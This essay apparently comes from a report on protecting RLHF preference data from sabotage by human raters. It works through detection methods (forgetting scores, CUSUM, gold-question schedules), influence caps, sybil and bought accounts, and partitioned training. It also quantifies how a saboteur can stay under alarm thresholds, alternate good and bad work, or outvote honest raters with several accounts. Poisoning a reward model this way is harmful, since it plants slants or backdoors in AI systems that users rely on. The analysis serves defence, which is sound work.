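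For most of these people, paying a trusted rater to help would be quicker than becoming one. Raters have some reason to refuse because they could lose future pay, and someone who earns $600 a week has more to lose than someone paid five cents a task. But a rater earning $600 a week on a six-week contract has $3,600 to lose at the start and only $600 in the final week, unless they expect the vendor to offer more work.

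## Noticing when a trusted rater changes

A rater might turn to sabotage because they planned to all along, had a change of heart, or were paid to. In each case, the new labels differ from the old ones, and a developer who notices quickly can limit the damage. The most familiar trust score, an average over all the rater's past work, is badly suited to detecting this change.

### Scores that forget

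Suppose a rater has passed 980 of 1,000 checks, for a score of 98%. The developer checks 5% of tasks and suspends anyone whose score falls below 90%. The rater then starts answering every task wrongly. After n failed checks, the rater's lifetime average is 980/(1,000 + n), which first drops below 90% at the 89th failure. Because one task in 20 is a check, the rater has given about 1,780 bad labels by then. At 60 labels a day, that takes 30 working days, which is the full length of a six-week contract.

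Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru (2009), in *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, describe the same weakness in file-sharing networks and online markets. The usual remedy is to let old results fade:

new score = λ × old score + (1 − λ) × latest result

The latest result is 1 for a passed check and 0 for a failed one, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old results fade. If λ is 0.98, each failure multiplies the rater's score by 0.98, taking it from 98% to 96.0%, 94.1%, 92.2%, 90.4% and then 88.6%. The alarm therefore goes off at the fifth failure, after about 100 tasks. In a set of 100,000 comparisons, 100 bad labels make up 0.1%, while the 1,780 that the lifetime average allows make up 1.8%, more than three times the share that misled Rando and Tramèr's reward model.

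A saboteur can avoid the alarm by lying less often. If they corrupt 5% of their labels and are 98% accurate on the rest, they pass about 93% of checks (0.95 × 0.98). Their lifetime average falls towards 93% and never sets off the alarm. The forgetting score also settles around 93%, but it depends mostly on the last 50 or so checks, so it sometimes dips below 90% by chance. The developer can't learn much from these dips, since an honest rater with an accuracy of 93% would have just as many. Raising λ to 0.998 would make the dips rare, but a rater who got every answer wrong could then fail 42 checks in a row, over about 840 tasks, without setting off the alarm.

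The alarm at least slows the saboteur down. A saboteur who corrupts 5% of 60 labels a day produces three bad labels a day, and needs 333 working days to corrupt 1% of 100,000 comparisons. But a saboteur who can avoid lying on gold questions keeps a score of 98%, whatever the value of λ.

### Alternating good and bad work

Some saboteurs may want to give many bad labels at once, for instance in a batch about an election. They can use an on-off attack, in which they return to honest work whenever their score nears the alarm threshold. Sun and Liu call this a traitor attack in *Security of Online Reputation Systems* and give the example of eBay sellers who behave well in many small sales, then cheat on expensive items.

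With λ at 0.98, a saboteur could fail four checks in a row, which lowers the score from 98% to 90.4%, and then pass the next 78 to bring it back to 98%. On average, that means 80 bad labels followed by 1,560 good ones. About 5% of the labels are bad, no more than if the saboteur had spread them evenly, so the attack lets them choose when to do harm without increasing the total harm. It is also risky, because the saboteur doesn't know which tasks are checks. A run of 80 bad labels has about a 37% chance of including five or more checks, which would set off the alarm.

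Hoffman and colleagues describe an oscillation attack, in which some members of a group behave well to rebuild their reputations while others cheat, and then they swap roles. At the settings above, a group of about 20 could always have one member cheating.

Fast forgetting also makes recovery easy. A rater whose lifetime average has fallen below 90% after 89 failures must pass about 4,360 checks in a row to get back to 98%. With λ at 0.98, a rater who has just set off the alarm needs to pass only 87. Sun and Liu report wide concern about systems that count only recent feedback, because such systems forget bad behaviour as fast as good.

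The developer could make trust faster to lose than to regain by using a λ of 0.98 after a failed check and 0.995 after a passed one. Regaining lost trust would then take about four times as many checks as it would with 0.98 after every check. But honest mistakes would also count for more. At these settings, an honest rater's score settles at about 92% if the rater is 98% accurate, and at about 83% if the rater is 95% accurate. The score of the saboteur who corrupts 5% of labels settles at about 77%. An alarm at 85% would usually flag this saboteur, but it would also flag the honest rater with 95% accuracy.

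Harsh penalties can also hurt honest raters. Hoffman and colleagues warn that if a system can't prevent false reports, attackers can use them to drive out honest participants. Among raters, a dishonest reviewer could fail an honest colleague's good work, or a colluding group could outvote that colleague. Designers don't all agree that recent behaviour should count for more. CORE, a system for wireless networks that Hoffman and colleagues examine, gives older observations more weight so that an occasional lapse does little harm to a good reputation. Another system, P2PRep, adjusts the weight of history according to how well a participant's reputation has been predicting their behaviour.

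Developers can also score each period separately, as *Reputation Management in Crowdsourcing Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Ignjatovic and colleagues, 2012) proposes for people who evaluate other workers' contributions. A rater who labels 300 pairs in a week gets about 15 checks. If 80 of the labels are deliberately wrong, the rater will fail about four checks. An honest rater with 98% accuracy has a less than 1 in 5,000 chance of failing four or more. Weekly scores are therefore good at exposing bursts of bad labels, but much worse at exposing the saboteur who lies steadily and fails about one check in 15.

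### A test for change

Statisticians have designed tests to detect a change as early as possible. One of the best known is the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial quality control.

The developer first chooses two accuracies, the rater's normal level and a lower level worth catching. Suppose they are 98% and 93%. A rater at the lower level is 3.5 times as likely to fail a check (0.07/0.02) and slightly less likely to pass one (0.93/0.98). The logarithms of these ratios are 1.25 and −0.052, so one failure is as strong a sign of trouble as about 24 passes are of normal work. The test then takes four steps:

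1. Start the rater's total at 0.
2. Add 24 for every failed check.
3. Subtract 1 for every passed check, but never go below 0.
4. Investigate when the total reaches 75.

An honest rater who fails one check in 50 gains 24 points with each failure and usually loses them all before the next. Someone who passes ten checks between failures reaches 24, 38, 52, 66 and then 80 points, and sets off the alarm at the fifth failure, after 45 checks. The total can't go below 0, so a rater can't build up credit. Someone who has passed 10,000 checks in a row sets off the alarm after four straight failures, just like someone who has passed ten.

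A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer wait before a saboteur is caught. The table gives the average wait before an alarm for an honest rater with 98% accuracy and for the saboteur who corrupts 5% of labels.

| Threshold | Checks before a false alarm | Checks before catching the saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 690 | 56 |
| 75 | 2,700 | 87 |
| 100 | 10,300 | 120 |

Each 25-point increase in the threshold cuts the rate of false alarms to just over a quarter and adds about 30 checks to the delay. That is a good tradeoff, but the delay is already long. At a threshold of 75, the saboteur completes about 1,740 tasks over 29 working days before the alarm, and corrupts 87 of those tasks. Over the same period, 1,000 honest raters would set off about 32 false alarms, so an alarm is a reason to look more closely at a rater's work, not to dismiss them.

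The test also can't reliably detect very low rates of sabotage. If a saboteur corrupts only 1% of labels, their accuracy is 97%, and their total still tends to fall. The developer needs a separate normal level for each rater. Otherwise, someone who has always been 95% accurate would gain a quarter of a point per check on average and eventually set off the alarm without having changed.

A saboteur can exploit this by making some harmless mistakes from the start. If the developer accepts 93% accuracy as normal for that rater, the saboteur can later replace the harmless mistakes with harmful ones. Their accuracy stays the same, so no test of accuracy will detect the change. The mistakes do lower the saboteur's score, which reduces their influence under weighting but not under gating.

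### Testing trusted raters less

Checks cost money, so a developer might reasonably focus them on new and doubtful raters. *Quest for the Gold Par* (El Maarry and Balke, 2018) proposes building a profile of each worker from what is known beforehand and using it to calculate how many gold questions that worker needs. On real crowdsourcing data, this method saved money and kept quality high.

Checking trusted raters less often works if reliability is a stable trait, but a patient saboteur can answer honestly at first to earn fewer checks. If a top score reduces the share of checked tasks from 5% to 1%, detecting a change takes five times as many tasks. The forgetting score would then take about 500 tasks to catch someone who answered everything wrongly, and CUSUM would take about 8,700 to catch a saboteur who corrupts 5% of labels. Liu and colleagues warn that using too few gold questions leaves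 the evaluation open to attack.

*CrowdEval* (Qiu, Squicciarini and colleagues, 2018) tested this kind of schedule on 10,947 answers from 267 Mechanical Turk workers, who had judged whether news sites were reliable. About a fifth of the workers gave bad answers, as instructed, in the first 12 rounds, and about half did so in the last 13. One method set each worker's share of gold questions at 100% minus their latest accuracy score, so a worker at 98% got 2%. This method took six or seven rounds to detect the increase in bad workers, probably because workers came and went, so their latest scores were often out of date.

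Qiu and colleagues' own method estimates the proportion of bad workers in the whole pool and gives everyone the same share of gold. In a live experiment, it raised the share of gold from zero to about 70% around the time that half the workers turned bad.

That result is impressive against a mass defection, but the method would be little use against a lone saboteur. The researchers calculated that even when a fifth of the workers were bad, the best share of gold was zero, because majority votes were still accurate enough to score people by. One saboteur among 1,000 raters would barely change the estimate for the pool, so nothing would trigger the method's checks.

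A developer can also test experienced raters less often without stopping entirely. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021), an Amazon study, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues had people draw boxes around faces in photographs. Some gold questions gave workers immediate feedback on their accuracy. When workers faced no such questions, or faced them only at the start, quality fell as they did more tasks. Quality held steady when one task in five was a check, and also when checks were frequent at first and dropped to one in 20 after the 50th task. The tapering schedule needed 11 checks in the first 100 tasks instead of 20. Some workers left after encountering the checks, which may explain part of the benefit.

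These workers had no reason to sabotage the boxes. Immediate feedback would help a saboteur by revealing which tasks were checks and when to start behaving again. But the final design also followed each failed check with another check, which would be useful even if the checks were hidden. Under that rule, someone who answered everything wrong would fail three checks within about 22 tasks, even if the developer normally checked only 5% of tasks.

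The developer could also base the number of checks on the task instead of the rater. Suppose 100 of 1,000 tasks concern a sensitive subject and the developer can make 50 checks. If it spreads them evenly, a saboteur who corrupts ten of the sensitive tasks has a 60% chance of avoiding every check (0.95^10). If it uses 25 of the 50 checks on the sensitive tasks, it checks a quarter of them, and the chance falls to 6% (0.75^10). Because these checks don't depend on the rater's record, a trusted rater gets no less checking on the tasks where it matters most.

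This approach requires the developer to guess what a saboteur would want to corrupt. Allahbakhsh and colleagues use pay as a guide to importance, giving more weight to evaluations of better-paid tasks. That makes sense in a market where cheats build a reputation on low-paid jobs, but every comparison in a rating project may pay the same. Sensitive comparisons also tend to lack a clear right answer, so an expert would have to do much of the checking.

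### Honest raters change too

A change in a rater's results doesn't show what caused it. The falling quality in the Amazon study could reflect tiredness, boredom or a loss of care, and nothing suggests that it was deliberate. Accuracy also fell as the number of faces in a photograph rose from one to 14. A batch of harder tasks can therefore lower a rater's accuracy even if the rater is working the same way as before.

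Raters of chatbot answers may also change under strain. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that people who work for long periods in distressing conditions may come to prefer answers that immediately comfort and validate the user. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and they report no direct evidence that it has changed preference labels.

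In their example, 20% of labels come from raters under strain, and strain makes those raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. A pair of answers that would otherwise split raters 50–50 then splits them 53–47 in favor of the comforting one, which widens the gap between the two rewards by 0.12. Reinforcement learning can amplify this small difference. In their formula for an ideally trained model, with a penalty of 0.1 for departing from the reference version, the odds of the comforting answer more than triple (e^(0.12/0.1) = 3.3). Honest raters who drift together could therefore slant a model more than a lone saboteur, and comparing them with one another wouldn't reveal the drift.

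Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose looking for sudden shifts in the labels around the time that instructions, model versions or vendor policies change. They would also check whether a rater's choices drift within a session or after a run of distressing prompts, and whether several raters change at the same time. If the drift disappears after controlling for subject, model and instructions, strain on the rater is a less likely explanation.

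The same comparisons can help find a saboteur. If one rater's accuracy falls by five points in a week when everyone else's falls by four, new instructions or harder tasks probably explain most of it. A five-point fall when nobody else's accuracy has changed deserves more attention, especially if it affects only one subject. Neither pattern is conclusive, because an honest rater may have had an unusually distressing batch or a bad week at home, and a clever saboteur could defect on the day the instructions change.

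After an alarm, a developer could start by asking the rater to explain some recent choices. If the rater misread a new instruction, the developer can correct the misunderstanding, and if the rater is tired, the developer can offer a break. A saboteur may have good excuses ready, but will have to invent a convincing reason for each bad label, and the developer can compare those reasons with other raters' explanations.

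### Repairing the damage

If the developer concludes that a rater has defected, it has to decide which of their old labels to distrust. In CUSUM, the standard estimate of when the change began is the last time the rater's total was 0. This estimate can be too late if the saboteur started cautiously. If the bad labels concern one subject, the developer should recheck all the rater's labels on that subject.

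The saboteur whom CUSUM catches after 1,740 tasks has submitted 87 bad labels by then. An expert who rechecks every task, at eight minutes each, would need 29 working days to find them. The model in *Minimizing Efforts in Validating Crowd Answers* helps experts choose what to check first by identifying the answers whose validation would do most to correct the results and expose faulty workers.

Deleting all the suspect labels is often cheaper. That would discard 1,653 good labels along with the 87 bad ones, but together they make up only 1.7% of a set of 100,000. The loss is more serious if the rater was one of the few who knew a subject or spoke a language. The developer also has to correct whatever those labels affected. If it scored other raters by their agreement with the saboteur, it must recalculate their scores. If the saboteur had become a reviewer or written rubrics, it may also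 need to recheck other people's labels and the verdicts of AI judges.

Deleting labels doesn't change a model that has already learned from them. The most reliable repair is to retrain the reward model without those labels, then repeat the reinforcement learning from a copy of the main model saved before the defection. The developer can first compare two reward models, one trained on all the labels and the other on all except the suspect's. If they score answers on the affected subject almost identically, the damage may be too small to justify retraining the main model. Further training on clean data takes less compute, but in the experiments by Souly and colleagues it weakened a backdoor only slowly.

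The developer would also have to trace and replace any training data or grades that the damaged model produced for a newer model. All of this depends on records that link each label to a rater, a date and the models trained on it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the preference datasets available for analysis often include timestamps but don't reliably identify the raters. A developer that buys labels without that information can't remove one person's work and may have to discard the whole batch.

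## Capping influence, and the problem of one person with many accounts

All of these tests take time and may never catch a saboteur who lies only where there are no checks. A developer can also use an influence cap, which limits how much any one rater can change, without trying to work out who is dishonest. Some caps are the same for everyone, while others rise as a rater proves useful.

### Earning influence by removing errors

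Resnick and Sami (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, describe a cap that rises. They designed it for recommender systems, which use other people's ratings to predict what someone will like, and which sellers have an obvious reason to manipulate. Their influence limiter works separately for each user who receives recommendations, known as the target:

1. The system starts with a prediction of how much the target will like an item.
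2. Each rating from someone else moves the prediction, and the system records how far.
3. When the target later rates the item, the system works out whether each move made the prediction better or worse. It adds any reduction in error to that rater's balance and subtracts any increase.
4. On the next item, the system shrinks the rater's influence so that even the worst possible rating couldn't do more harm than the balance covers.

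A new account with a balance of zero could never earn anything, so each new account starts with a small allowance of c/n, where n is the number of fake accounts the designer wants to withstand and c is the most harm the designer will accept from all of them together.

Suppose c is 100 points of error, the amount from one completely wrong prediction, and n is 100. Each account then starts with 1 point. A rater can risk half of their balance on each rating, so one honest mistake doesn't use it all up. Predictions start at 50%, and the first rating can move one by half a point, to 50.5%. If the target likes the item, the error falls from 50 points to 49.5, and the rater's balance rises to 1.5. Each correct rating multiplies the balance by 1.5, and each wrong one halves it. After ten correct ratings the balance is 57.7 points, and the eleventh can move a prediction by almost 29.

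If a patient saboteur starts lying at this stage, the first lie does 28.8 points of harm, the second 14.4 and the third 7.2. The lies add up to at most 57.7 points, and the ten honest ratings had already removed 56.7 points of error. The net harm is therefore at most 1 point, the original allowance, even if the saboteur spent months building trust.

A hundred such accounts can do at most 100 points of net harm, which is c. You can add up their totals because the system measures each rating against the prediction left by the previous one. For the same reason, copying earns very little. If an honest rater has already moved a prediction from 50% to 90%, a second account that agrees can gain at most the last ten percentage points. Resnick and Sami also note that a rater who wants as much influence as possible does best to rate honestly.

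The cap limits only net harm, so a saboteur can still be helpful on ten unimportant items and then use all the influence gained to do harm on one that matters. Resnick and Sami accepted this deliberately. They argue that a cap that can rise ignores less of what good raters know than a proposal by Wagman and Conitzer, which limits each person's effect on every vote. The limit of c also applies to each target separately, so an attacker who misled a thousand targets could do that much harm to each.

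Another limitation is that the measure counts only the immediate change in a prediction. A rating can also do damage later, for instance by changing which users the system treats as similar to the target. Resnick and Sami consider this a serious threat because an attacker can often work out how a well-known algorithm will respond.

### What honest raters lose

Honest newcomers start with the same tiny allowance as fake ones, so at first the system uses little of the information they provide. Resnick and Sami proved that the information lost from each honest rater grows at most in proportion to log(n/c).

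In the example, a rater who is always right needs ten ratings to build a balance of 57.7 points, and one who is right 80% of the time typically needs about 22. If the designer wanted to withstand a million fake accounts instead of 100, the starting allowance would fall to 0.0001 points, and the two raters would need about 33 and 71 ratings. Honest raters would therefore wait a little over three times as long in exchange for protection against 10,000 times as many accounts. That is worthwhile if they stay for months, but on a project with 10,000 raters and 100,000 labels, the average rater would provide only ten labels.

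Resnick and Sami also proved that every system with the same protection must lose this much information from honest raters in the worst case. An attacker can open many accounts that guess at random, and some will start with a run of lucky guesses. It takes many ratings to tell a lucky guesser from someone who knows the answers, and a system that trusted people sooner would sometimes trust the guessers. The loss grows with the number of fake accounts, so a system that could withstand an unlimited number would have to ignore honest raters completely.

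### Systems that tolerate a lot of bad data

Another approach accepts that much of the data may be false and limits how far it can distort the results. Van Roy and Yan (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, proved that for one class of recommender algorithms,

distortion ≤ (1/n) × ln(1/(1 − r))

The letter n now stands for the number of products that the user receiving recommendations has already rated, and r is the share of the data that comes from manipulators. Distortion is the average gap between the system's predictions and those it would have made from honest data alone. Van Roy and Yan measure this gap with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.

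The bound applies to "linear" algorithms, which in effect mix two sets of predictions, one from the honest data with a starting weight of 1 − r and one from the manipulated data with a starting weight of r. Each time the user rates a product, weight shifts towards whichever set predicted the rating better. The probability that the mixture assigns to any series of ratings is at least 1 − r times the probability that the honest data alone would assign. Taking logarithms shows that the total distortion can't exceed ln(1/(1 − r)), and dividing by n gives the bound on the average.

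If manipulators supply 10% of the data, the distortion after 21 ratings is at most ln(1/0.9)/21, or about 0.005. Van Roy and Yan also show that accuracy falls by no more than the square root of half the distortion, which here is 5 percentage points. A system that would have been right 80% of the time is therefore still right at least 75% of the time. If manipulators supplied half of the data, 139 ratings would be needed to get the same bound.

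Van Roy and Yan added fake ratings to a public set of Netflix ratings to test three algorithms. A linear algorithm and a closely related one stayed within the bound. A nearest-neighbour algorithm, which predicts from the users with the most similar histories, far exceeded it. Commercial systems widely used nearest-neighbour algorithms at the time.

But the bound covers only the average over many products. An attacker with 10% of the data could in principle use up the whole 0.105 on one product, enough to cut accuracy on that product by up to 23 points. Van Roy and Yan cite earlier studies which found that attackers could do this effectively by promoting one product and rating everything else as an honest user would.

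In *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, Christiano (2016) gives a guarantee that holds even if most users are malicious. In the model, users repeatedly choose whether to try something, such as a film or a restaurant. Those who try it find out how good it was, on a scale from −1 to 1, and honest users share what they learn. In a preprint with the same title, Christiano (2014) proved that over k interactions per user, the loss each dishonest user adds grows no faster than k^(2/3). Eight times as many interactions therefore cause at most about four times the loss, so the loss per interaction shrinks. No system can bring the growth below k^(1/2), because honest users need some bad experiences to learn whom to distrust.

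The system can tolerate a malicious majority because it never has to decide which users are right. It guarantees that every group that follows the rules, including groups with incompatible tastes, does nearly as well as if it had ignored everyone else. This would be ideal for protecting an honest minority. But a developer who trains one model for everybody has to choose between the groups or blend them, and a malicious majority would then matter a great deal.

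Christiano also assumes that users can verify one another's identities and that each user sees their own result. The influence limiter restricts the damage per fake account more tightly but, unlike Christiano's system, relies on the same people advising the same target many times.

### One person, many accounts

All of these guarantees weaken as an attacker gains accounts or a larger share of the data, and someone who secretly runs several accounts, called sybils, can gain both. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) studied this problem in networks of computers that check one another's work, and proved that without a central authority to certify identities, one participant can pose as several under any realistic conditions.

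Suppose a network admits anyone who can solve a hard puzzle. An attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest member can solve ten puzzles at once and gain ten identities. If the network sets the puzzles at different times, the attacker can solve them one after another and gain as many identities as they like. Letting existing members vouch for new ones doesn't help, because a few false members can vouch for any number of others.

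An entry test for raters has the same weakness. It shows that someone can do the work, but one person can pass it under several names. A vendor can act as the central authority that Douceur's networks lack and certify its own raters. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, the authority must ensure that each person gets only one identity, which in practice means a manual or in-person check, and must find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

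Some workers keep several accounts in case a platform suspends one for breaking its rules, according to *The Secret Life of Data Labelers*. A spare account is therefore poor evidence of sabotage, but it makes bans less effective. In *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2007) use the term "whitewashing" for abandoning a bad reputation and starting afresh.

Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, calculated how much whitewashing harms everyone else. In their model, strangers meet in pairs. If both cooperate, each gains 1, and if both cheat, neither gains anything. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 2 and the other loses 1. When names are free and people trust newcomers, a cheat can take a new name every round and gain 2 each time.

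The remedy is to have newcomers cooperate in their first round while established players cheat them. Anyone who repeatedly cheats and changes names then alternates between losing 1 and gaining 2, an average gain of 0.5 per round, while someone who keeps a good name gains 1 per round. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large group where people sometimes make mistakes, no stable arrangement produces much more cooperation than this, so honest newcomers have to put up with distrust because cheaters can change their names.

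A new rater's dues might be a few weeks of low-paid or low-influence work. This would discourage someone who expected to be banned often. But a patient saboteur plans to do that work anyway, and can do it on several accounts at once so that losing one is a small setback.

A person with several accounts can also use them to raise one another's agreement scores. Suppose three raters judge each pair of answers, and honest raters agree with one another 73% of the time, as OpenAI's screened contractors did. One person secretly controls two of the three accounts judging 100 pairs and always gives the same answer from both. If those answers are honest, each account agrees with the other 100% of the time and with the third rater 73% of the time, for an average of 86.5%. If the person reverses their honest choice on 20 of the pairs, the average is still 82%. They could reverse more than half of their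 choices before either account scored below 73%, while the honest third rater would look unreliable.

Someone with two accounts can also cheat when raters review each other's work. They can submit obvious rubbish from one account and flag it from the other, which makes them look like a vigilant reviewer on the second account.

### Accounts for sale

An attacker may not need to build up any of these accounts. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes people on Facebook and WhatsApp who offer accounts for Outlier, CrowdGen, Echolabs and Prolific. Business Insider's *AI training is booming* found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake AI-training accounts. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters contacted it.

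Much of the trade in accounts exists because platforms pay more in some countries than in others, so a worker in Kenya can earn more through a Spanish or American account. A seller called Felix asked an AlgorithmWatch reporter posing as a Spanish resident for a phone number and photo ID. Felix would then open an Outlier account through a residential proxy, which would make the internet traffic appear to come from a home in Spain. Felix claimed to get ten accounts ready for work each day. Some workers rent accounts instead of buying them. One Kenyan worker reported splitting the earnings equally with the owner of a Canadian account.

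Some sellers swindle their buyers. The reporters paid one seller $70 for an account and $30 for a supposed extra, but the seller then demanded $50 more and never handed anything over. Platforms also catch some of the fake accounts. A man who said he managed a team of workers complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates suspicious accounts.

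These reports are good evidence of a market in accounts, but weaker evidence of a market in trusted accounts. "Ready to task" means only that an account has got through sign-up, not that it has a record of months of good work. Still, people who sell or rent new accounts might well do the same with old ones.

Someone who bought an account with a good record would be trusted without spending months earning that trust or having to improve the model first. Building the record over three months could cost someone with better-paid options about $18,200, while the new accounts on offer cost around $100. An account with a high score would presumably cost more than a new one, but the price would have to be much higher before building one became cheaper.

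Friedman and Resnick mention a model by Tadelis in which skilled people sell their names to less skilled ones, which makes a good name less informative but not worthless. The same is probably true of trust scores as long as most owners keep their accounts. But this helps little against sabotage, because a developer may be able to tolerate a few account buyers who do poor work but not one who wants to plant a backdoor.

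The sale of an account can leave traces, such as a new device, new payment details or a different pace of work. A vendor that noticed them could reset the account's trust score until it had checked who was using it. Renting out an account is harder to spot because the owner keeps the same bank account and can pass repeated identity checks.

### Making extra accounts expensive

Outlier's repeated face checks could expose an account that has changed hands, but not an owner who passes the check and then lets someone else work. *Web fraud enters a new age* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that criminals sell complete synthetic identities, capable of passing identity checks, for as little as $200. At that price, fifty would cost $10,000, which a government could easily afford. Checking people in person would be more secure, but slow and expensive for a company with 900,000 freelancers around the world.

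Stricter checks also require workers to give up more privacy. Friedman and Resnick propose a compromise, the "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. A trusted organisation checks who someone is and issues them one pseudonym for each area of activity, and encryption keeps the pseudonym separate from their real name. If all rating work counted as one area, a person banned by one vendor couldn't start afresh with another. Honest raters could benefit too, because their records would follow them when a developer changed vendors. But a wrongful ban would also follow them, so they would need a reliable way to appeal.

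A vendor could instead take a deposit for each account and keep it if the rater turned out to be a saboteur. Friedman and Resnick warn that entry fees keep out people who have little to gain from joining. At the median wage of $15 an hour, a rater would have to work 67 hours to earn a $1,000 deposit. The deposit would also be a weak deterrent unless the vendor could prove sabotage. With a 10% chance of proof, a saboteur would expect to lose only $100.

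Delayed pay doesn't require raters to have savings, and it gives them more to lose in the final week of a contract. If the vendor paid wages four weeks late, a rater earning $600 a week with no more work lined up would have $2,400 at stake instead of $600, and would be more expensive to bribe.

But many workers can't wait a month for their wages, and some companies would abuse the power to withhold them, as some customers did on Mechanical Turk. Even a fair company would have false alarms, so it should withhold wages only after someone has examined the evidence and heard the rater's side. These penalties would do little to deter a saboteur whose sponsor covered the losses.

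### When nobody learns the right answer later

The influence limiter depends on the target's later rating to show which raters helped. Preference labeling doesn't naturally produce a later rating, but a developer could create one by asking an expert to judge a random 5% of the pairs after the raters have finished. The expert would be the target, and raters would gain or lose credit only on those pairs.

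Building trust would then take 20 times as many labels. In the earlier example, a rater who was right 80% of the time would need about 440 labels to build a balance of 57.7 points. At 60 labels a day, that is a little over seven working days, which is manageable in a six-week contract. But a saboteur would lose points for only one lie in 20, so the average net harm could reach 20 times the allowance. The developer could restore the original limit, at least on average, by making the allowance 20 times smaller. Honest raters would then need about 760 labels, or 13 working days.

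These figures assume that the expert's judgement is a good guide to the truth, but it isn't for close calls. If only 60% of careful people prefer answer A, a careful rater agrees with the expert 52% of the time, and a saboteur who always chooses B agrees 40% of the time. The careful rater then gains credit very slowly, and the saboteur loses it slowly. The expert's own influence has no cap, so a saboteur who became the expert would escape the limiter.

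The limiter's failure to account for later harm also matters more for preference labels, because they do their harm later, when a model trains on them. A developer could measure that harm by comparing reward models trained with and without a rater's labels, as it might after a rater defects. But doing this for every rater would be expensive, and it would miss a backdoor unless the expert's pairs happened to include the trigger.

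The other two systems don't transfer directly either. Users of Christiano's system find out for themselves whether they chose well, but feedback raters never do. Van Roy and Yan's formula applies to certain recommender algorithms, not to reward models. Their result is still encouraging, because 139 honest ratings can keep the average distortion small when half of the data is false. A small set of expert labels might help a developer discount bad labels, but that would need testing.

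### Fixed caps and random assignment

The simplest cap limits the share of labels any one rater can supply, and it requires neither a trust score nor known correct answers. In a set of 100,000 comparisons, a 0.1% cap allows each rater at most 100 labels, which is less than two days' work. A saboteur who wants to corrupt 5% of the set then needs 50 accounts.

The project also needs at least 1,000 raters, and the developer learns little about each one. If 5% of labels are checked, a rater who gives 100 labels faces only about five checks. Strict caps therefore make track records less useful, unless the vendor keeps a rater's score from one project to the next. Hiring more people raises training costs and gives colluding workers more chances to recognise gold questions.

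A cap on each rater's share of the whole dataset can also leave one rater with disproportionate influence over a small subject. If 2,000 of 100,000 comparisons concern an election, a rater who can choose tasks could use all 100 of their labels there and supply 5% of the data on that subject. If the platform assigns tasks at random, the same rater will get about two election comparisons. But if only lawyers can judge the legal answers on a specialist project, the platform can randomise those tasks only among lawyers.

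Random assignment also makes it more useful to have several raters per pair. Suppose 1,000 accounts judge 100,000 pairs, with three accounts on each pair and equal votes. Someone who controls ten accounts can submit 3,000 labels. If they can choose their tasks, they can put two accounts on each of 1,500 pairs and outvote the honest rater every time. If the platform assigns tasks at random, they will have a majority on only about 27 pairs.

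| Accounts the saboteur controls | Pairs they control if they choose tasks | Pairs they control under random assignment | Ties they can break under random assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,500 | 27 | 800 |
| 50 | 7,500 | 710 | 3,700 |
| 100 | 15,000 | 2,800 | 6,600 |

The last column counts pairs rated by one of the saboteur's accounts and two honest raters who disagree, assuming honest raters disagree 27% of the time. Random assignment therefore protects well when one answer is clearly better, but much less well on close calls. In the third column, ten times as many accounts control about 100 times as many pairs, so catching even some of the saboteur's accounts makes a big difference.

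Ideally, a cap would apply to people instead of accounts. *Iolaus* (Molavi Kakhki, Kliman-Silver and Mislove, 2013) proposes a way to do this for review sites such as Yelp, using friendships between members. The system treats each friendship as a pipe with a fixed capacity, and a reviewer's weight is the amount that can flow from them to the person reading the reviews. Someone can create any number of accounts and link them to one another, but the few friendships that connect those accounts to honest people still limit their combined weight.

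Molavi Kakhki and colleagues allow a sybil attacker to gain a little weight. A rule that allowed no gain would exclude almost everyone, because it would have to give zero weight to anyone connected to the reader by more than one route, in case that person was a second account belonging to someone on one of those routes.

Remote raters seldom have a network of friends on the platform, so a vendor would need something else that is hard to duplicate, such as a bank account. But Iolaus has another defence, designed against bought reviews, that could also work for preference labels. It replaces each rating with its rank among the same person's ratings. A developer could apply this to Meta's scale of preference strength, so that a rater who called every choice "significantly better" would have no more influence than one who called every choice "slightly better".

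### Limiting a rater's effect during training

A developer can also cap influence while training the reward model, for example by randomly dividing the raters into groups and training a separate reward model on each group's labels. With 1,000 raters in 50 groups of 20, one account can corrupt only one of the 50 models, no matter how good its record is or how clever its false labels are.

The developer then takes a majority vote of the models. If 36 pick answer A and 14 pick answer B, a saboteur would have to corrupt 11 models to produce a tie, so ten accounts can't change the result. If the vote is 26 to 24, one account may be enough to tie it. But each model learns from about 2,000 comparisons instead of 100,000, and will probably be much less accurate. Using fewer groups would give each model more data but also each account more influence.

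Another method limits how far one rater's labels can push the reward model at each step of training, and adds random noise to mask the remaining effect. This is a form of differential privacy, which researchers developed to stop a model from revealing whose data it had learned from. Its strictest form guarantees that adding one person's data multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. A smaller ε gives a tighter limit but requires more noise.

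Suppose ε is 0.1 and the reward model would have a 1% chance of acquiring a certain slant without any sabotage. One account could raise that chance to at most 1.1%, and ten accounts to at most 2.7%. For 50 accounts, the upper bound is 148 times the original chance, which is more than 100%, so the guarantee provides no protection. The limit on influence must also apply to all of a rater's labels together. Common versions of the method apply it to each training example separately, which would give much weaker protection against someone who supplied 1,000 examples.

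Both methods can override honest raters who know something that others don't. If only three of the 1,000 raters can read Welsh, their labels affect at most three of the 50 reward models, and the other 47 will determine which Welsh answer is rated higher.
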